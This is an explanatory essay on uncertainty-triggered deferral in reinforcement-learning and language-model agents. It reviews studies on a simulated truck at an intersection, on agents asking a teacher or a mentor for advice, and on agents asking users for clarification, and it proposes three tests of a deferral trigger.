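An agent can lose much more by finding out alone. Suppose a bad machine takes 1,000 from the agent instead of paying 0. The mean payoff of a pull is now −450, so an agent without help does best to take the safe 45 on each of ten decisions, for a total of 450. With the answer, it expects 10 × 72.5 = 725, so the answer is worth 275.

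An agent could estimate how much an answer would help and ask when that outweighs the downside of asking. *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) names this criterion, "value of information", as an alternative for its framework. The framework itself uses uncertainty to decide whether a student agent asks a teacher, reuses earlier advice through a learned model of the teacher, or acts on its own.

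### Known risks that need approval

An agent may also need to defer because a gamble is too risky to accept without permission. Suppose a purchasing agent knows that a deal gains 1,000 with probability 0.9 and loses 5,000 with probability 0.1, which gives a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 1,800. The agent has nothing left to learn about these odds, but its owner might want to approve any deal with a standard deviation above 1,000.

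Return variance makes sense for this rule because the deal doesn't become safer as the agent learns. The agent is asking for permission, not information about the deal. The owner can answer once for all deals of the same kind, by raising the limit or forbidding them.

Variance is still a crude measure of such risks, because it counts unusual gains as well as losses. A deal that gains 6,000 with probability 0.1 and otherwise breaks even also has a standard deviation of 1,800. If the owner worries about losses, a limit on their probability or size would be a better rule.

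### Two thresholds at an intersection

An agent can use separate thresholds for known risk and for ignorance. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, tested this on a simulated truck that must cross an intersection while giving way to cars. Objects near the road hide some of the traffic, and the agent can't be sure whether an approaching car will turn or go straight. Every second, it chooses to stop, keep its speed or go. The reward is 10 for crossing, −10 for a collision and −10 for coming too close to another vehicle. The cars never brake for the truck, so bad decisions are more likely to end in a collision.

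Their method, EQN, uses ten ensemble members that each learn a return distribution. Each member adds a fixed random network to its output, so that the members disagree more where they have little data. It stores each new experience with probability ½ and computes its training target from its own estimates, which lets ignorance about later states carry back to earlier ones. If *Z*<sub>k,τ</sub> is quantile τ of the return according to member *k*, the agent acts on its own only if both conditions hold:

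$$\mathrm{Var}_\tau\big(\mathbb{E}_k[Z_{k,\tau}]\big) < \sigma_a^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{Var}_k\big(\mathbb{E}_\tau[Z_{k,\tau}]\big) < \sigma_e^2$$

The first variance is the same aleatoric estimate as in UA-DQN. The second is the variance of the members' mean returns, which estimates value uncertainty.

If either condition fails, a backup policy stops the truck, provided it can still stop before the intersection. If it can't, the truck takes the agent's recommended action, because stopping in the middle of the intersection could cause more collisions. With a maximum braking rate of 3 m/s², a truck travelling at 15 m/s needs 15² / (2 × 3) = 37.5 m to stop. A warning that comes when the truck is closer than that can't change what it does, so the agent has to recognize uncertainty about the intersection while the truck is at least 37.5 m away.

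Hoel and colleagues trained each agent for three million steps with five random seeds and tested it on 1,000 new episodes. These are the averages in dense traffic, with the thresholds given as standard deviations:

| Agent | σ<sub>a</sub> | σ<sub>e</sub> | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | none | none | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| EQN | none | none | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| EQN | 3.0 | none | 0.6% | 33.8 s |
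| EQN | 2.0 | none | 0.5% | 38.4 s |
| EQN | 1.5 | none | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| EQN | 1.0 | none | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| EQN | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

Lowering the aleatoric threshold prevents collisions but makes the truck slower. In one example with a single network that learns a return distribution, a car had slowed down behind a turning car. The agent expected the car behind to turn too, so "go" had the highest mean return. But the return variance was 12.0, because that car might drive straight on. With an aleatoric threshold below √12 ≈ 3.5, the truck waited and avoided a collision. Waiting helps because the truck can soon see what the car does, much as the helper can see how the coin will land.

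The last two rows show why a separate epistemic threshold is useful. With only an aleatoric threshold of σ<sub>a</sub> = 1.5, 0.3% of episodes still end in a collision. Lowering that threshold to 1.0 eliminates these collisions but adds 23.9 seconds to the average crossing, while adding an epistemic threshold eliminates them and adds only 1.7 seconds. The safety comparison rests on few events, about three collisions per 1,000 episodes, but the difference in time is large. Hoel and colleagues suggest that some dangerous situations are so rare in training that the agent still has high epistemic uncertainty about them.

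Hoel and colleagues can also train their agents to be cautious by maximizing the average of the worst returns. In sparse traffic, training on the worst half of returns cut collisions from 10.8% to 0.1% and increased crossing time from 15.8 to 24.0 seconds. Each level of caution requires retraining, whereas the thresholds can be adjusted after training. They rightly criticize earlier work that changed the level of caution after training, because the learned returns describe a policy the agent no longer follows. But their thresholds have a similar problem, because the learned returns don't account for the backup policy.

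In tests of unfamiliar situations, the cars' maximum speed was up to 25 m/s, compared with 15 m/s in training. The truck started near the intersection with a clear view, which reduced the role of chance. Without an epistemic threshold, collisions increased significantly with the cars' speed. With a strict enough threshold, collisions stayed close to zero, but more episodes ran out of time because the truck didn't cross. These tests varied only the epistemic threshold, so they don't show how often return variance would have missed the danger.

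Good performance in familiar traffic doesn't guarantee that the epistemic threshold will work in unfamiliar traffic. Changing the scale of the random networks or the number of ensemble members had relatively little effect on collisions in familiar traffic. But if either was too small, the agent often failed to recognize fast cars as unfamiliar. The thresholds also depend on the size of the rewards, so multiplying every reward by 10 would require multiplying both thresholds by 10.

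### Asking a teacher

The trained truck didn't learn from stopping, so it would stop for the same fast car again. An agent that asks a teacher can learn from the advice. Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave an agent's network five output heads that each estimate the value of every action. When the variance across heads, averaged over the actions, exceeds a threshold (0.11 in a grid world and 0.1 in the Atari game Pong), the agent asks the teacher what to do.

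In the grid world, the agent gets 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for falling into a hole. Next to a hole, it has a 25% chance of falling in whatever it does. If its expected return when it doesn't fall in is at least 0, the return variance there is at least 0.25 × 0.75 × 1² = 0.19. An agent that applied the same threshold to return variance would therefore keep asking beside every hole, even after learning the grid perfectly.

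Da Silva and colleagues' agent stopped asking before it had used all the advice available. They compared it with importance advising, in which the teacher gives advice where its value estimates for the best and worst actions differ most. Their agent matched importance advising in the grid world and beat it in Pong, using less advice in both. The Pong comparison averages 20 runs and shows only 60% confidence intervals, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

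Importance advising measures how much the choice matters, and the variance across heads measures what the student doesn't know, but neither measures both. For example, suppose two actions have values 60 + *x* and 50 + *x*, where *x* is unknown and has standard deviation 50. Both values have variance 2,500, but the agent already knows that the first action is better by 10, so asking which action to take would be pointless. The relevant uncertainty is about the difference between the two values, and that uncertainty is 0 here.

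Nuttall (2022), in *Uncertainty Methods in Active Reinforcement Learning*, found evidence in favour of an aleatoric trigger. The thesis compares an ensemble and dropout with a "variance network", which predicts a mean and a variance for the training target of each action. Each agent could ask for advice 2,000 times, and the results average 15 random seeds:

| Task | Summed reward: ensemble | Summed reward: variance network | Questions: ensemble | Questions: variance network |
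|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1,254 | 1,463 | 1,653 | 409 |
| Acrobot | −12,857 | −11,154 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Mountain Car | −10,818 | −10,906 | 174 | 2,000 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,992 | 1,967 | 427 | 1,924 |

The question counts cover the first 100 episodes of Cartpole and the first 150 of the other tasks. The variance network's lead in reward was statistically significant on Cartpole and Acrobot, and the two methods performed about equally on the other tasks. Nuttall also tried an adaptive threshold, which compares the current uncertainty with recent values and rises as the agent's rewards improve. With this threshold, the variance network had the highest summed reward on all four tasks, although its lead on Mountain Car was small.

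These results are hard to dismiss, but they probably don't show that randomness in the environment is a good reason to ask for advice. In Cartpole, Acrobot and Mountain Car, the current state and action fully determine the next state, so the variance network has almost no randomness to learn. Its output probably reflects errors and changes in the agent's own value estimates. Like squared TD errors early in learning, this output can be a rough sign of the agent's ignorance. It was unreliable on Mountain Car, where it rose above the threshold around episode 50 and stayed high after the agent had used up its questions.

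### Deferring to a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an idealized agent that defers without using a variance threshold. The agent has a posterior over models of the world and another over models of its mentor, who may be a human or a policy already known to be safe. It takes the most probable world models, in order, until they cover a chosen share of the posterior, such as 95%, and then finds the policy with the best worst-case value across those models.

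To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent draws one world model and one mentor model from its posteriors and calculates the mentor's value in that world. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value plus a random positive amount, or if its own worst-case value is 0.

The two gambles show how this differs from a variance rule. Suppose the value is the average reward per step, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agent can always take a safe 0.45. A machine pays either 1 at every step or almost 0 at every step. The agent considers both equally likely and is sure that the mentor would play the machine. The agent's best worst-case value is 0.45, from the safe option. Half the time, it draws a world where the mentor gets 1, and it then defers if the random amount is less than 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. If that amount is uniform between 0 and 2, this has probability 0.275, so the agent defers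 with probability ½ × 0.275, or about 14%. Now suppose the machine is instead a coin that the agent knows pays 1 or 0 at even odds. The agent's worst-case value is 0.5 and no mentor can expect more, so it never defers, despite the return variance.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of deferring approaches 0 over time, while the value of the agent's policy approaches or exceeds the mentor's. A return-variance trigger can't guarantee that deferring becomes rare, because randomness that never goes away can keep the variance above the threshold. Cohen and Hutter also prove that, with high probability, a sufficiently pessimistic agent never causes an unprecedented event in a class the designers choose, and the mentor causes any that do occur.

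The proofs assume that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the agent's models. The calculations are generally intractable because the environment has so few restrictions. The agent is therefore more useful as a standard for judging practical deferral rules than as a design to build.

### Language-model agents

Language-model agents often have to decide whether to ask what a user meant. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends asking for clarification when a request is ambiguous, and retrieving information or deferring when the agent does not know a fact. It also warns that agreement between several agents may reflect correlated errors, since they may share training histories. The same problem arises when ensemble members agree because they trained on the same data.

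If a user asks for a shirt without giving the colour, the colour may look like chance to the agent, but the user knows which one they want. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) cites an argument by Kirchhof and colleagues that uncertainty from an ambiguous request is irreducible when the request is made but reducible if the agent can ask. Calling it aleatoric or epistemic therefore doesn't settle whether the agent should ask.

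At each step, Matsnev's agent rates its confidence that the chosen action will help complete the task (action confidence) and how incomplete the user's request is (request uncertainty). It asks for clarification when request uncertainty is at least 0.5. The two ratings distinguish a difficult task from an unclear one, but because they are the model's own ratings, they don't separate return variance from value uncertainty.

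Matsnev tested five language models, including GPT-5.1, on shopping and household tasks, with half of the requests deliberately incomplete. Performance was measured by F1, which combines the share of the agent's clarifying questions that were needed with the share of incomplete requests it caught. On the household tasks, the two-number method raised the average F1 by 73% over an agent that reported one confidence score, and by 36% over one that also remembered its past confidence scores. The two-number method had the highest F1 for all five models on the shopping tasks and for four of the five on the household tasks.

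The right threshold depended on the model. On the household tasks, GPT-5.1 caught 62% of incomplete requests with a threshold of 0.25 but only 4% with 0.75. DeepSeek-v3.2-exp caught about 98% at both, and asked fewer unnecessary questions at 0.75. The extra self-assessment may have slightly reduced task success, which averaged 28.6% with one confidence score and 27.0% with the two-number method.

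All three methods were overconfident in their actions. Some confidence scores still appeared to predict failure well, but Matsnev traced part of this to the length of the runs. Failed household tasks took more steps, and one score, the geometric mean of the agent's confidence over all steps, tended to be lower for longer runs. When Matsnev replaced the confidence values with random numbers, this score separated successful from failed tasks about as well as before. A signal can therefore predict failure without carrying any information about what the agent knows.

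*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tests models that place pieces following a helper's instructions. The models asked more questions when their stated beliefs were more spread out, which suggests that they respond to uncertainty. But this spread was too weak a signal to trigger questions cleanly when a model was about to make a mistake. GPT-5.5 asked for clarification in 6.2% of turns with images and 8.8% of turns with text, while GPT-4.1 did so in 3.5% and 1.6%, respectively.

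### Three tests of a trigger

Because the same update rule can learn either variance, a designer should check how a trigger behaves instead of relying on its name. Three changes to the agent's experience separate the candidates:

| Change | Return variance | Value uncertainty | Total predictive variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data about a familiar state | Settles at a fixed level | Falls toward 0 | Settles at the return variance |
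| Independent noise added to the rewards | Rises and stays higher | Rises, then falls toward 0 with more data | Rises and stays higher |
| An unfamiliar state with predictable outcomes | Stays low | Rises | Rises |

In the data test, the designer gives the agent more experience of the same state and checks that it eventually stops asking. Da Silva and colleagues' trigger behaved this way, but Nuttall's variance network on Mountain Car did not. Repeating one observation many times isn't enough, because that could make an ensemble's members agree without teaching them anything.

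In the noise test, the designer adds noise to the rewards without changing their averages. Adding independent noise with variance 10,000 to the fair coin's payout raises the return variance from 2,500 to 12,500, however many flips the agent sees. After 100 flips, the noise raises the variance of the average payout from 25 to 125, so an agent with a threshold of 100 has good reason to ask again. After 10,000 flips, the noise raises that variance only from 0.25 to 1.25, and the agent should ignore it. The designer should run this test with plenty of data.

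Nuttall ran a similar test on a regression problem with 2,000 examples and noise that varied by region. The variance network's intervals contained almost exactly the right share of the noisy outcomes, while those of the ensemble and dropout were much too narrow. Nuttall interprets the narrow intervals as poor calibration, but the ensemble's may be appropriate for deciding when to ask about averages, because that decision should largely ignore noise the agent has already observed many times. To test calibration for this purpose, the designer should compare the intervals with the true averages instead of individual outcomes.

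To test the agent on unfamiliar inputs, the designer withholds some states from training and checks whether the agent asks when it meets them. Some of these states should have predictable outcomes and resemble familiar ones, because otherwise a return-variance trigger could pass by reacting to noise. Hoel and colleagues' fast cars are a good example, since the truck had a clear view of them. But a trigger that recognizes fast cars may still miss other kinds of unfamiliar situations, such as a car driving on the wrong side of the road.
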